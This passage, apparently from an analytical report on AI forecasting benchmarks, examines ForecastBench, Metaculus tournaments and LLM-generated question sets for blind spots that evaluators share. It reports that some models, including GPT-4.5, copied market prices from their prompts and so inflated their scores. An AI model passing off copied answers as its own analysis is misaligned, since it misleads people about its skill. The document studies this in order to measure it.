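Data-series questions have exact definitions, which makes them good tests of careful reading. Bastani and colleagues cite a question on whether the Philippines would have more riots in a given 30-day period than the 30-day average over an earlier 360 days. For small counts, the probability of exceeding the average is often not 50%, though the wording may suggest it is. Suppose riots occur at random at a steady rate of one every 30 days, and the earlier average was exactly one. The probability of more than one riot is then 26%. An evaluator that misreads "more than" as "at least" would calculate 63%.

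The answer to a question can also depend more on the publication schedule than on the subject. The international chess federation publishes its ratings monthly, so Khademalsharieh's official rating was very unlikely to change between July 21 and July 28, however well she played. An evaluator that gave her a 10% chance of reaching the threshold in that week might be well informed about chess but not have accounted for the schedule.

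Data revisions can also mislead an evaluator. Karger and colleagues resolve data-series questions using the latest available figures, so the outcome can change if a publisher later corrects its data. The evaluator should therefore forecast the corrected figure, whereas a question about the first official estimate of GDP requires a forecast of that initial estimate.

Sometimes a question's definition has to change. Good Judgment Open's *Between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025, how many total fatalities* concerned deaths in the Pakistani province of Balochistan, as counted by ACLED. After the available ACLED data changed, the organisers switched to weekly totals, which added the six days before the original period. If evaluators all miss the answer after such a change, the new definition may be the cause, so researchers should store every version of the resolution rule.

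### A statistical forecast as the reference

The past values of a data series are public, so it is easy to check whether information available at the time could have corrected an error. If a simple calculation from those values gives better forecasts than several evaluators do, and the evaluators all err in the same direction, they have missed information that was available to them.

For a share price, researchers can take every 30-day period in the past ten years and count how often the price rose by more than 10%. If it rose that much in 3% of them, the reference forecast is 0.03. This method also avoids assuming a normal distribution, which tends to underestimate how often prices make very large moves. For a temperature, the calculation should use past periods from the same time of year.

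ACLED already publishes statistical forecasts through its Conflict Alert System (CAST), which predicts the number of political violence events in every country for each of the next six four-week periods. ACLED's *CAST monthly results* also contain the observed numbers for past periods. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, the system uses the errors of past forecasts to set the range around each new one. Researchers can use the same errors to calculate the probability that the number of events will exceed a question's threshold. Suppose the system predicts 40 events and the threshold is 50. If the actual number exceeded the forecast by more than 10 in 12 of 60 past periods, the reference forecast is 20%. The question should use the same four-week periods and types of event as the system, or the two forecasts will not be comparable.

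The difference p − r shows where the evaluators depart from the reference. If they are above it mainly for series that have recently risen and below it for series that have recently fallen, they are probably extrapolating trends. They may also know something that the past values don't show, such as an announced merger.

There seem to be few comparisons of language models with a simple statistical forecast on ForecastBench's questions. The best-known comparisons are with people, which is the wrong test for some series. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that nobody would have hired superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a city, because meteorological models produce those forecasts. Beating the meteorological models would be a more notable achievement for an AI model than beating superforecasters.

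### What data series leave out

Most data series provide hundreds of similar past cases, but a one-off decision may have none. A high score on share prices and temperatures is therefore weak evidence that evaluators can judge whether a government will accept a ceasefire. Interest rates are a partial exception, since each change in the series is a decision by a central bank. But central banks change rates too rarely for a program to generate many independent questions about them, and an evaluator can score well on most of those questions by expecting no change.

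Data-series questions also don't test how evaluators handle conflicting testimony. If the police and the protesters give different accounts of a demonstration, ACLED's staff decide how to record it, and the evaluator only forecasts the resulting count. Evaluators that all tend to believe official accounts could still forecast that count accurately.

### Scores against human forecasters

In July 2024, Karger and colleagues gave 200 ForecastBench questions to people as well as models. They recruited 500 members of the public, who answered 20 questions each in a one-hour survey, and 39 superforecasters, who had nine days to answer 20 each. The superforecasters first worked alone, then could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The researchers scored the median forecast of each group.

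Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate model overall, did better than the public on the data-series questions, with a Brier score of 0.138 against 0.153. The superforecasters scored 0.118. On market questions, Claude did worse than the public (0.107 against 0.089, with the superforecasters at 0.074). The combined scores for Claude and the public were therefore almost level, at 0.122 and 0.121, and did not show Claude's advantage on data series.

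Giving Claude the latest value of each series did not change its data-series score, and also giving it news articles raised the score slightly, to 0.142. Its remaining errors were therefore probably not due to ignorance of recent events. Claude may have used the latest values poorly, but this cannot be confirmed from the scores alone.

The models also had to forecast pairs of events, for example whether two French weather stations would both be warmer. With these questions included, the best model scored 0.130 and the superforecasters 0.076 (lower is better). The superforecasters had not forecast the pairs, so the researchers multiplied their separate probabilities as if the events were independent. The models therefore did much worse than a method that ignored any connection between the events. Forecasting pairs is a good candidate for a shared blind spot, and researchers should test it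 again on current models.

The superforecasters' scores have been in use since 2024, while the models and questions have changed. Bastani and colleagues adjust for question difficulty to compare forecasters who answered different questions. For data-series questions, they treat each score as the sum of a forecaster effect, a question effect and chance, and estimate the two effects from the scores of everyone who answered. GPT-4.5, released in 2025, had no questions in common with the superforecasters, so comparing them depends on other models that link the two sets of questions.

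This adjustment can hide a shared blind spot. Suppose all current models miss a change in the economy that superforecasters would have noticed. Every model does badly on the affected questions, so the calculation treats those questions as harder. No superforecaster answered them, so the data don't show that the models were at fault. Researchers looking for blind spots should use the unadjusted forecasts and outcomes.

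### The parity claim of July 2026

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues projected that AI models would match superforecasters on data-series questions in June 2026, with a 95% interval from November 2025 to April 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that AI systems did so in May. It also reports that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the two kinds of question combined.

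The leading system came from Cassi AI. A test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, and the p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. The tests found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between these systems and the superforecasters, but this does not show that they were equally accurate.

The evidence was stronger for data series alone. On a preliminary leaderboard that includes only these questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. Such leads can be temporary, though. Good Judgment noted that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the same leaderboard in March 2026, but only one of them still did in April. Seventeen entries are stronger evidence than four, although a single set of questions can favor many entries by chance.

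The Forecasting Research Institute cautioned that the superforecasters last took part in 2024 and that the statistical comparison with them becomes less reliable over time. The confidence intervals overlap substantially, and the Institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI superiority. It also acknowledged that language models may have an advantage on data-series questions, which involve looking up a lot of data and working out base rates.

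Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that superforecasters in the 2024 exercise worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. The group stage weakens the first objection, but the scores are more than two years old. More recently, Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by a margin far too small to be statistically significant. That result makes near-parity more plausible, though it comes from a different set of questions.

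The Institute announced a new superforecaster round, quantile questions and updated data-series questions for autumn 2026. None seems to have appeared by early December. A new round would be particularly useful for finding blind spots because it would provide human forecasts to compare with current models' forecasts on the same questions. The 2024 forecasts cannot serve that purpose because current models may have learned the outcomes during training.

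Even exact parity would not rule out a shared blind spot. Models could gain enough from knowing historical data well to offset a systematic error on one class of questions, so the error would not show up in their average score.

### Training for known templates

Good Judgment also argues that superforecasters had no chance to prepare for the data-series questions in 2024, whereas AI developers now can. The templates and sources are public, and developers have a strong incentive to train for them. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, but Karger and colleagues do publish the questions, forecasts and outcomes, and offer them for training AI models.

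The Institute does not seem to have replied to this objection directly. Karger and colleagues argued earlier that sampling evenly across sources and topics prevents models from overfitting to one type of question. Even sampling gives developers a reason to do well on every type, but it doesn't stop them from training for each one. Replacing the templates would be a better answer, and the promised update to the data-series questions might replace them.

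Training on old questions can teach a model how often each template resolves Yes, though not how new questions will resolve. If "protests will increase by at least 10%" comes true one time in five, a model that always answers 0.2 will match the base-rate reference, with a Brier score of about 0.16. Using this frequency is good forecasting, but the score misleads people who take it as evidence of skill on subjects that have no archive of similar questions.

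The more serious danger for tests of shared blind spots is that rival developers will train on the same archive. If inflation expectations mostly fell during the years it covers, models from several companies could all learn that "higher than today" usually resolves No for that series, and all be wrong when the trend reverses. Researchers can check for this by keeping some templates and series private and matching them to the public ones in horizon and threshold distance. If the evaluators do much better on the public questions, their scores are partly due to training on the templates.

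## Questions from prediction markets and forecasting tournaments

Questions about one-off decisions, such as whether a company will apply for a stock market listing by March, mostly come from prediction markets and forecasting tournaments. People write them one at a time, and the platform's users usually supply a crowd forecast. ForecastBench takes half of each question set from four of these platforms. People bet real money on Polymarket and play money on Manifold, while Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative combine the probabilities their users submit.

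### How questions get onto a platform

The way prediction market questions are written and selected favours subjects that many people already follow. Someone has to care enough about a subject to write a question on it, and the platform needs a rule for settling the answer. A platform may therefore ask whether a school reform will pass by June, but will rarely ask whether the reform will improve teaching. Karger and colleagues also choose questions with a lot of trading, which tend to be of higher quality. Each step is sensible, but if evaluators share a blind spot about an obscure subject because few people write about it, the resulting questions are unlikely to expose it.

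The platforms also differ a good deal in what they cover. The table counts the questions available from the two largest when ForecastBench began.

| Subject | Polymarket | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 468 | 18 |
| Politics and governance | 188 | 128 |
| Economics and business | 154 | 55 |
| Science and technology | 15 | 172 |
| Security and defence | 12 | 109 |
| Healthcare and biology | 3 | 71 |
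| All subjects, including others | 914 | 722 |

ForecastBench samples evenly across categories, which keeps sports from taking up half of the Polymarket questions, but three health questions are still too few to test medical judgment.

Only questions with a known outcome can show who was right, which narrows the selection again. One Metaculus question in ForecastBench is whether the Cavendish banana will fall below half of world banana exports before 2035. It opened in 2018 and may stay open until the end of 2034. Good Judgment noted in April 2026 that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions had resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons.

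Platform questions also tend to resolve No, perhaps because people like to ask about dramatic changes. According to Metaculus, about 70% of the questions on its main feed resolve No. In its tournaments for AI forecasters, the share was 80% in the second quarter of 2025 and 67% in spring 2026. Evaluators that all underestimate change would therefore have looked more skilful in the earlier tournament than in the later one.

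### Two uses of a crowd price

A crowd price can serve as the reference forecast. In the earlier example, five evaluators gave 90% to an event that did not happen. If the market price was 0.88, either the evaluators were unlucky or the traders made the same mistake. If the price was 0.55, the traders saw a reason for doubt that all five evaluators missed or dismissed, and similar questions would be worth testing.

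But the price can only do this job if the evaluators have not seen it. Let a be the probability an evaluator would reach by its own analysis, r the price, and w the weight the evaluator gives to the price when it can see it. Its forecast is then

p = w × r + (1 − w) × a

and its distance from the reference is

p − r = (1 − w) × (a − r)

Suppose that five evaluators would forecast between 0.85 and 0.95 without seeing the market price, the price is 0.60, and each evaluator gives it a weight of 0.9. Their forecasts will then lie between 0.625 and 0.635. They now agree to within one percentage point instead of ten, because they all rely on the same price. Their shared departure from the market has also shrunk from about 0.30 to 0.03, which is small enough to be mistaken for noise. If the event does not happen, they will all have large errors in the same direction, but most of each error will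 come from the market price.

Researchers can estimate the weight by asking for two forecasts on the same question, one with the price and one without:

w = (forecast with price − forecast without price) / (r − forecast without price)

An evaluator that moves from 0.90 to 0.63 when it sees a price of 0.60 gives the price a weight, w, of 0.9. An estimate from a single question would be too noisy, so researchers should estimate w over many questions at once. A high weight isn't a fault in itself, because markets are often well informed and a forecaster who wants to be accurate should take their prices into account. But a test of the evaluators' own analysis needs the forecasts they make without seeing the price.

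In ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues also score market questions that are still open, using the squared distance between a forecast and the previous day's crowd forecast. This gives them provisional scores quickly, and crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the deadline nears. Until a question resolves, though, an evaluator that copies the crowd gets an almost perfect score, while one that has correctly spotted the crowd's mistake loses points. Researchers looking for shared blind spots should therefore score only resolved questions.

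### Copying on ForecastBench

ForecastBench has two leaderboards. On the Tournament leaderboard, the prompt for a market question includes the crowd forecast, usually about ten days old. On the Baseline leaderboard, models get neither the crowd forecast nor external tools.

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.5 still led the Tournament leaderboard on market questions, although several newer models had joined. It was copying the market prices in its prompts. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and differed from them by a median of half a percentage point.

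Copying the market price had also obscured how quickly models were improving. The best models' Brier scores on market questions improved by about 0.015 a year when the models could see the price and by 0.036 a year when they could not.

The exact matches are better evidence of copying than the correlation, because any good forecaster will correlate strongly with a good market. In a Metaculus survey from 2025, one developer observed that language models tend to forecast in steps of five or ten percentage points. A model that answers 5% when the market price is 5% may therefore have reached that number independently, but an exact match at 37% was probably copied.

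In the original ForecastBench results from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the same prompt, had a Brier score on market questions of 0.133 without the price and 0.107 with it, or about 63.5 and 67.3 on the Brier Index. The human forecasters saw the price too. For example, their survey form for a question about deepfakes and elections showed the latest community forecast of 29%. The superforecasters' score on market questions therefore reflects both their own analysis and how well they used a price.

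### The reanalysis of August 2026

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) makes a much larger comparison, using 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions from 33 rounds of ForecastBench. Dominus, a pseudonymous author, published the method and linked to the code. For each forecast, Dominus subtracted the market's squared error on the question from the forecaster's, so a positive average means the forecaster did worse than the market. Dominus then resampled each entry's questions 2,000 times to see how far the average could vary by chance.

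Of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better.

Dominus's opening describes the 442 as worse than the price "they were handed", but the test compared them with the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the one in the prompts. On 3,175 questions with both prices known, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. An entry that copied the price it saw would therefore do slightly worse than the benchmark, and over enough questions the difference could become significant. The 442 may also include ForecastBench's own runs that were not given a price, which Dominus does not list among the exclusions.

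Another comparison in the same post uses the older price. Of 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 scored no better than a forecaster who submitted the shown price unchanged. These score comparisons don't include a significance test, but they support the same general conclusion that most entries added nothing to the price.

The absence of any significant winner is weaker evidence, because with 527 tests a single entry would have needed a p-value below about 0.0001 to survive the correction. An evaluator with a modest but real advantage over the market could easily miss that threshold. The system from Cassi AI (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median forecast (p = 0.017) came closest.

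Dominus argues that these two p-values need no correction because other people had already singled out both forecasters. That is fair for the superforecasters, who have been the standard of comparison since 2024, but less convincing for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute drew attention to Cassi in July because it had risen above the superforecasters on market questions, and Dominus then tested it on what must have been many of the same questions. The correction is meant for cases like this, where someone picks the top entry from a long leaderboard and tests it on the same data, and a test on new questions would settle the matter.

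### The gain from seeing the price

ForecastBench runs its own models on identical questions with and without the market price. Dominus matched 2,916 pairs of these forecasts from 30 runs and found a median gain of 15.66 Brier Index points from seeing the price. Scores rose in 29 of the 30 runs. The median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always forecasting 0.5.

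The gain for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 was only about four points. This isn't strictly comparable with the 15.66-point gain, because a strong model has less to gain and Claude's 2024 scores also included unresolved questions. Still, the difference suggests that a price may not help every evaluator by 15.66 points, so researchers should measure the effect themselves for a group of strong evaluators.

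Half of the market questions in the reanalysis had prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1. Independent forecasters will often agree with the market on these questions because the answer is nearly settled. This makes it harder to tell whether outside entries copied market prices, since their developers don't publish their prompts. One anonymous entry, red-lizard, came within half a percentage point of a market price on 67% of its questions. Some of those matches probably reflect copying, but a forecaster who had never seen the market might also give 1% to an event that traders price at 1%. Dominus acknowledges that resembling a price does not show how a forecaster produced its number.

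Nearly settled questions can show whether evaluators give remote possibilities too much weight, but they are of little use for testing how evaluators weigh conflicting evidence, because little of the evidence still conflicts. In the reanalysis, forecasters did best relative to the market on questions priced closest to 50%. Their Brier score relative to the market was 0.035 better on those questions than on the nearly certain ones, a difference about twice the superforecasters' overall advantage over the market.

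### The score for submitting the price

Dominus also calculated what a forecaster would score on ForecastBench by submitting the shown price every time. The calculation needs two quantities. One is C, the market's average Brier score across all the resolved questions, using the price on the due date. The other is d, the average difference between the forecaster's Brier score and the market's on the questions that the forecaster answered. The published score is

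score = 100 × (1 − √(C + d))

On August 11, 2026, C was 0.0769. Submitting the price from the due date makes d zero and gives a score of 72.26. The shown price was less accurate by 0.0076, so for a forecaster who copied it

score = 100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) = 70.93

The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so both did better than they would have by copying either price. They may still have started from a price and adjusted it. ForecastBench's own models were given the price, but their median score of 68.1 was almost three points lower than they would have scored by repeating it.

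The line moves as more questions resolve, because C changes, so a score from one month cannot be compared with a line from another. In April, the score for submitting the due-date price was 76.31, four points higher than in August.

The Institute's documents confirm the main facts behind this calculation. Bastani and colleagues say the prices are typically ten days old and that ForecastBench measures a question's difficulty by the market's Brier score. Karger and colleagues reported in 2024 that the most accurate models all had access to the crowd forecast. Dominus writes that ForecastBench fills in missing forecasts with 0.5, whereas Karger and colleagues gave missing market forecasts the crowd's value. The rule may have changed, but the discrepancy does not affect the counts because Dominus excluded filled-in forecasts. The counts come from Dominus's calculations, and the Institute does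 not seem to have published its own.

### Good Judgment's objections

A month earlier, in "Not So Fast", Good Judgment had correctly objected that the Institute's July announcement of parity did not mention copying, although the Institute had itself disclosed the problem nine months before. Good Judgment added that nobody had explored whether the top systems were forecasting independently or aggregating market prices "with extra steps". The reanalysis partly answers this by showing that copying alone cannot explain Cassi's score, but the score cannot be used to determine how much of the system's forecast came from the market.

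Good Judgment also describes a test by the *Financial Times*, which compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The AI system did about as well as the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, it named two market trackers, CME FedWatch and Polymarket, as the starting points for its forecast. An evaluator that can search the web may therefore use the market price even if the prompt leaves it out. In Metaculus's 2025 survey, 7 of 19 developers said that their bots looked for forecasts on similar questions or markets. Researchers can check the search logs for such lookups or control what evaluators can search.

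Following the market can give evaluators a shared blind spot. According to Good Judgment, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung towards expecting the Federal Reserve to stop raising rates, while superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. Evaluators anchored to those futures would all have made the same mistake, even if they came from different companies and had nothing else in common.

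This is a single favourable case that Good Judgment chose itself. Its other example, from September 2025, is even weaker. The superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but the resulting difference in Brier score on that one question is less than 0.01.

The remaining objection in "Not So Fast" is to ForecastBench's market questions, which are supposed to require judgment about novel events. Good Judgment points to two that it considers data questions because sports databases and climate records can settle them: whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

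Researchers should sort prediction-market questions by the reasoning they require, and should not assume that a question requires judgment because it came from a market. The main test is whether past data allow a good statistical forecast. They clearly do for a question about July's temperature, where recent months and the long-term trend narrow the range. They help less for a question about two footballers, since so much depends on a few matches, injuries and the coaches' decisions. Whether a database can settle the question is the wrong test, because a database can settle almost anything. ACLED's records could settle whether fighting continued after a ceasefire, yet forecasting the ceasefire would still take political judgment.

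### An expert panel hidden from the bots

Metaculus avoids the copying problem by collecting a reference forecast in private. Its spring 2026 FutureEval tournament ran from January 7 to April 15 and had 173 bots, AI forecasting programs built by Metaculus and outside developers. Metaculus launched 327 questions and annulled 30, leaving 297 to score. The questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15.

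Ten professional forecasters, or Pros, answered 99 of the scored questions. Metaculus chose these questions at random from each week's batch, subject to some scheduling constraints, so they were broadly representative of the tournament. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had each question only for the last hour and a half of that period and could not see the Pros' forecasts or discussion.

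The bots could still look elsewhere, since some questions also appeared on the main Metaculus site and other platforms may have had similar ones. The separation is also incomplete for the Pros, who may use AI tools in their research. When Metaculus asked them in 2025 why they had improved, they gave more credit to learning to work as a team than to AI tools.

To compare the groups, Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten Pros and those of the ten best bots. It picked the bots by their results on questions the Pros had not answered, so a bot could not join the team through lucky guesses on the 99. For each Yes-or-No question, the comparison was

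score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

If the bots gave 60% to the eventual outcome and the Pros gave 75%, the score was −22.3. The average over the 99 questions in spring 2026 was −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. In relative terms, the bots typically gave the eventual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did in 2025, and about 1% less in 2026. Good Judgment said in July that the Pros had led every one of these tournaments by a large margin, which does not fit the spring result.

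The Pros beat the bots on 64% of the questions, more than chance would normally produce if each group were equally likely to win. But the bots' wins were often larger. This could be because the Pros were more confident. Suppose an event has a 90% probability, and one group forecasts 95% while the other forecasts 90%. The more confident group will win by a small margin nine times out of ten and lose heavily the tenth time, even though the other group's forecast is correct. The win rate alone therefore doesn't show that the bots were missing something.

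### Did the bots make the same mistakes?

Metaculus does not identify any class of questions on which most of the bots erred in the same direction. The closest it comes is a breakdown by question type. In spring 2026, the bots' team did worse than the Pros on Yes-or-No questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02), and better on numerical ones (+3.47). Multiple-choice questions had also been the bots' weakest type in the first two quarters of 2025, so the pattern may be real, but the spring 2026 score is based on only nine such questions. A poor team score also doesn't show that the individual bots favoured the same wrong option.

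After the spring tournament, 37 developers gave advice to other developers, and one theme was that misread resolution rules and edge cases cause catastrophic misses. If several bots overlook the same exception in the rules, they may all be confidently wrong. Metaculus used AI to find the themes and warns that some may rest on misperceptions, since few developers test their changes properly. In the 2025 survey, another developer called a bias towards Yes a major issue, but that was one bot in a season when 80% of the Yes-or-No questions resolved No.

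A common prompt can also produce a shared error. Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots with different language models but the same instructions, which included advice to give extra weight to the status quo. That advice is sensible when most questions resolve No. But if all 65 bots underestimate a sudden change, researchers can't tell whether the error comes from a blind spot the models share or from the prompt.

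Combining bots brought little improvement after the first few. On the questions the Pros also answered, the top bot scored −4.51 alone, teams of two to ten scored about −2, and larger teams did worse. The differences among the smaller teams were mostly noise. The best bots may share their remaining mistakes, or each additional bot may be weaker than the last.

A better test would use the Pros' median as the reference forecast for each bot. Metaculus has published the individual forecasts from the 2025 season, so anyone could try this on older bots. The main obstacle is that there are too few questions. The Pros answered 63 Yes-or-No questions in spring 2026, and the tournament covered 17 subject categories, which leaves fewer than four per category on average. The organisers would be more likely to find a shared blind spot if they gave the Pros several dozen questions from each of two classes.

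## Questions written by language models from news and event calendars

Prediction platforms rarely have several dozen questions of the same kind. A language model with web access can write hundreds of questions on any subject a researcher wants to test, including one-off decisions that no data series covers. But the model may have the same blind spots as the evaluators that answer its questions.

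### From 2,500 texts to 1,499 questions

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates every step, from choosing topics to recording outcomes. In six days in autumn 2025, it produced 1,499 yes-or-no questions due to resolve between October 15 and December 31. Agents, which are language models that can search the web and read pages, did most of the work.

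1. The system started from 2,500 texts, called seeds. Of these, 2,000 were recent news articles and 500 were explanations of long-term revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500 share index.
2. An agent researched each seed and drafted up to seven rough questions, which gave 14,073 drafts in total.
3. Another agent refined each draft by defining its terms and naming the source that would settle it. This agent could also change a numerical threshold to make the outcome less certain.
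4. Further agents rated each question's quality, its clarity and whether an AI agent would later be able to find the answer. A question needed the top rating on all three.
5. A program grouped questions with similar meanings, and Claude Haiku 4.5 looked for duplicates in each group.

Only 11% of the draft questions were kept. Without seeds, the models proposed repetitive or overly broad topics. Without web access, they wrote outdated questions, such as whether a space mission would fly in 2025 after it had already been postponed to 2026.

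| Topic | Share | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators' decisions and new policies | 22.5% | 337 |
| US government policy | 12.6% | 189 |
| The economy and financial markets | 11.7% | 176 |
| Security and foreign relations | 11.2% | 168 |
| Lawsuits and investigations | 10.0% | 150 |
| Diplomacy over Gaza | 8.1% | 121 |
| Sports and politics | 6.5% | 97 |
| Hurricanes and other extreme weather | 5.6% | 84 |
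| Iran's nuclear program | 4.1% | 61 |
| Commercial spaceflight | 3.9% | 58 |
| COP30 climate talks | 1.9% | 29 |
| Elections | 1.9% | 29 |

The topics follow the news of late September 2025, so there is a lot about Gaza and little about science. To check for variety, Bosse and colleagues had GPT-5.2 compare 180 pairs of questions, each pair from the same topic. In 70% of the pairs, the questions shared no person, organisation or event. But that test can miss a question cluster. One question was whether negotiators would secure the release of at least ten hostages from Gaza, and another was whether a UN count of aid trucks would reach 2,170 in December. The wording hardly overlaps, but a ceasefire would affect both answers.

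### Annulments, errors and scores

In January 2026, three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro resolved the questions. Two used the same prompt and the third used a different one. When they disagreed, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 acted as a tiebreaker. A human expert then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions and found that the system had made four mistakes. It had annulled only one of the three questions that the expert annulled, and it had given two others the wrong outcome.

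Bosse and colleagues turned these counts into estimated rates with a standard formula, which treats every possible rate as equally likely beforehand:

estimated rate = (cases found + 1) / (questions checked + 2)

This gives a rate of 4/102, or 3.9%, for questions that need annulling (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%) and 5/102, or 4.9%, for resolver errors (1.6% to 9.8%). Bosse and colleagues consider the annulment rate better than Metaculus's 8%, but the interval for that rate includes 8%. Outside forecasters rated 149 of the questions. They accepted about 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and called 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

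The researchers collected evidence on each question in October and gave it to the models, which then made their forecasts without searching further.

| Forecasting model | Model that gathered the evidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | 0.155 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.179 |

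About 29% of the questions resolved Yes, so the base-rate reference would have scored 0.207. Larger and newer models did better, which suggests that more skilled forecasters score better on these questions. Extra research also seemed to help. On a sample of 500 questions, Gemini 3 Pro's score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when it also received forecasts on several related subquestions, though the research for those subquestions took place two days later.

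All five models overestimated how often events would happen. Their average forecasts were between 0.37 and 0.42, roughly 0.08 to 0.13 above the share of questions that resolved Yes. With this many questions, luck would typically move the mean by about 0.01 if the questions were independent. Clusters of related questions allow larger chance errors, but probably not large enough to explain the gap. The models could have done better by using the fact that about 70% of Metaculus questions resolve No. The overestimate is therefore a good candidate for a shared blind spot, but researchers would still need to find out which class of questions is responsible. They would also need to vary the evidence, because an article that GPT-5 missed was missing for three of the five models.

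### When the writer and resolver share the blind spot

The agents that drafted questions were told to avoid near-certain outcomes, and those that refined them aimed for a probability between 30% and 70%. This makes some shared errors much easier to find than others. If the writer and the evaluators all give an event a 50% chance when the right figure is 20%, the event falls within the target range, and the outcomes of such questions will expose the error. But the writer will probably never ask about an event that they all give a 1% chance, even if the right figure is 15%.

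Bosse and colleagues found many questions that their system had wrongly passed as uncertain. For example, questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved No. The model that wrote the questions seems to have overestimated how quickly institutions act, just as the evaluators overestimated how many events would happen. Bosse and colleagues had planned to discard questions with a forecast below 2% or above 98%, but kept them because there were so few. Such questions are worth keeping because they can reveal errors about which the models are confident.

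The resolvability check creates another gap. The agent had to judge whether "an agent just like yourself" could find the answer with more than 95% confidence. According to Bosse and colleagues, current agents struggle with search forms, pages that load content only after a click, and long PDF documents. The check therefore tends to remove questions whose answers are in such places. Evaluators would have the same trouble finding evidence there, so the system may be removing the questions on which they are most likely to share a blind spot.

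A wrong outcome can hide a blind spot even when the question itself has passed every check. The three Gemini agents disagreed on 131 questions. The two with the same prompt disagreed on 70, while each disagreed with the third on 100 to 102. Sharing a prompt evidently made their answers more alike, and all three also ran on the same model. The Opus agent agreed with the Gemini majority in 74% of the disputes where there was a majority, but it never reviewed the other 1,368 questions, so a mistake that all three Gemini agents made would have gone unchallenged.

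All five annulments came from Opus, so the Gemini agents alone would have annulled nothing. If 3.9% of the questions needed annulling, there should have been about 58 annulments, and even the bottom of the interval implies about 16. Dozens of defective questions may therefore have received a Yes or a No, in which case evaluators gained or lost points on them for no good reason.

One of the wrong outcomes was for a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organisations linked to Venezuela to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents resolving the question found no reports of this in their searches and wrongly took that as proof that it had not happened. An evaluator that made the same mistake, forecasting No because it had found no news of new sanctions, would have received credit for a correct answer.

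If events in a class happen with frequency f, the resolver overlooks a share m of them, and the evaluators' average forecast is p, then

measured signed error = p − f × (1 − m)

Suppose that evaluators give obscure official actions a 10% chance on average, that 30% of them happen, and that the resolver misses half of those. The true signed error is −0.20, but the measured error is only −0.05. If questions about such actions make up 5% of the set, the resolver's mistakes on them add less than one percentage point to the overall resolution error rate. An overall rate of 4.9% therefore doesn't guarantee that the recorded outcomes are reliable in every class of question, and a random audit of 100 questions would include only about five from this class.

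Gemini 3 Pro was also both the main resolver and the best forecaster, so its errors in resolving questions could have favored its own forecasts. A wrong outcome changes the gap between two forecasters' squared errors by twice the difference between their forecasts. With forecasts 0.2 apart, almost 4% of all outcomes would have to be wrong in Gemini's favor to produce its whole lead of 0.015 over GPT-5. The expert found two wrong outcomes in 100, one in each direction, so resolution errors probably did not create the lead, but they may have exaggerated it.

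### Other writers, other resolvers and rejected drafts

People can supply ideas for questions that a language model would not generate. A customs lawyer or a hospital pharmacist could list decisions that specialists are watching but that rarely make the news. Event calendars are another source, since they list court hearings, parliamentary votes, product launches and data releases before anyone knows the outcomes, and often before journalists cover them. Researchers should draw entries at random and have the model write a question for each one, even if it rates the answer as obvious.

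Using models from several developers to write the questions should also help, but only partly, because Kim and colleagues found that accurate models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Researchers can measure the benefit by having each model write part of the set. If evaluators show a large signed error only on questions written by other developers' models, their own developer's models have probably been avoiding the subject. When questions are resolved, a model from a second family and a person should likewise check the disputed outcomes and a random sample of the unanimous ones.

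Bosse and colleagues' system rejected 12,574 drafts. To learn what the checks removed, researchers could sample 200 rejected drafts, set aside those that are truly unanswerable, and collect the evaluators' forecasts on the rest before the outcomes are known. Resolving a question by hand took an average of 13 minutes, so 200 would take about 43 hours. If the evaluators' mean signed error is much larger on the rejected questions than on the accepted ones, the checks have been removing questions that reveal a blind spot.

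### Questions written after the outcome

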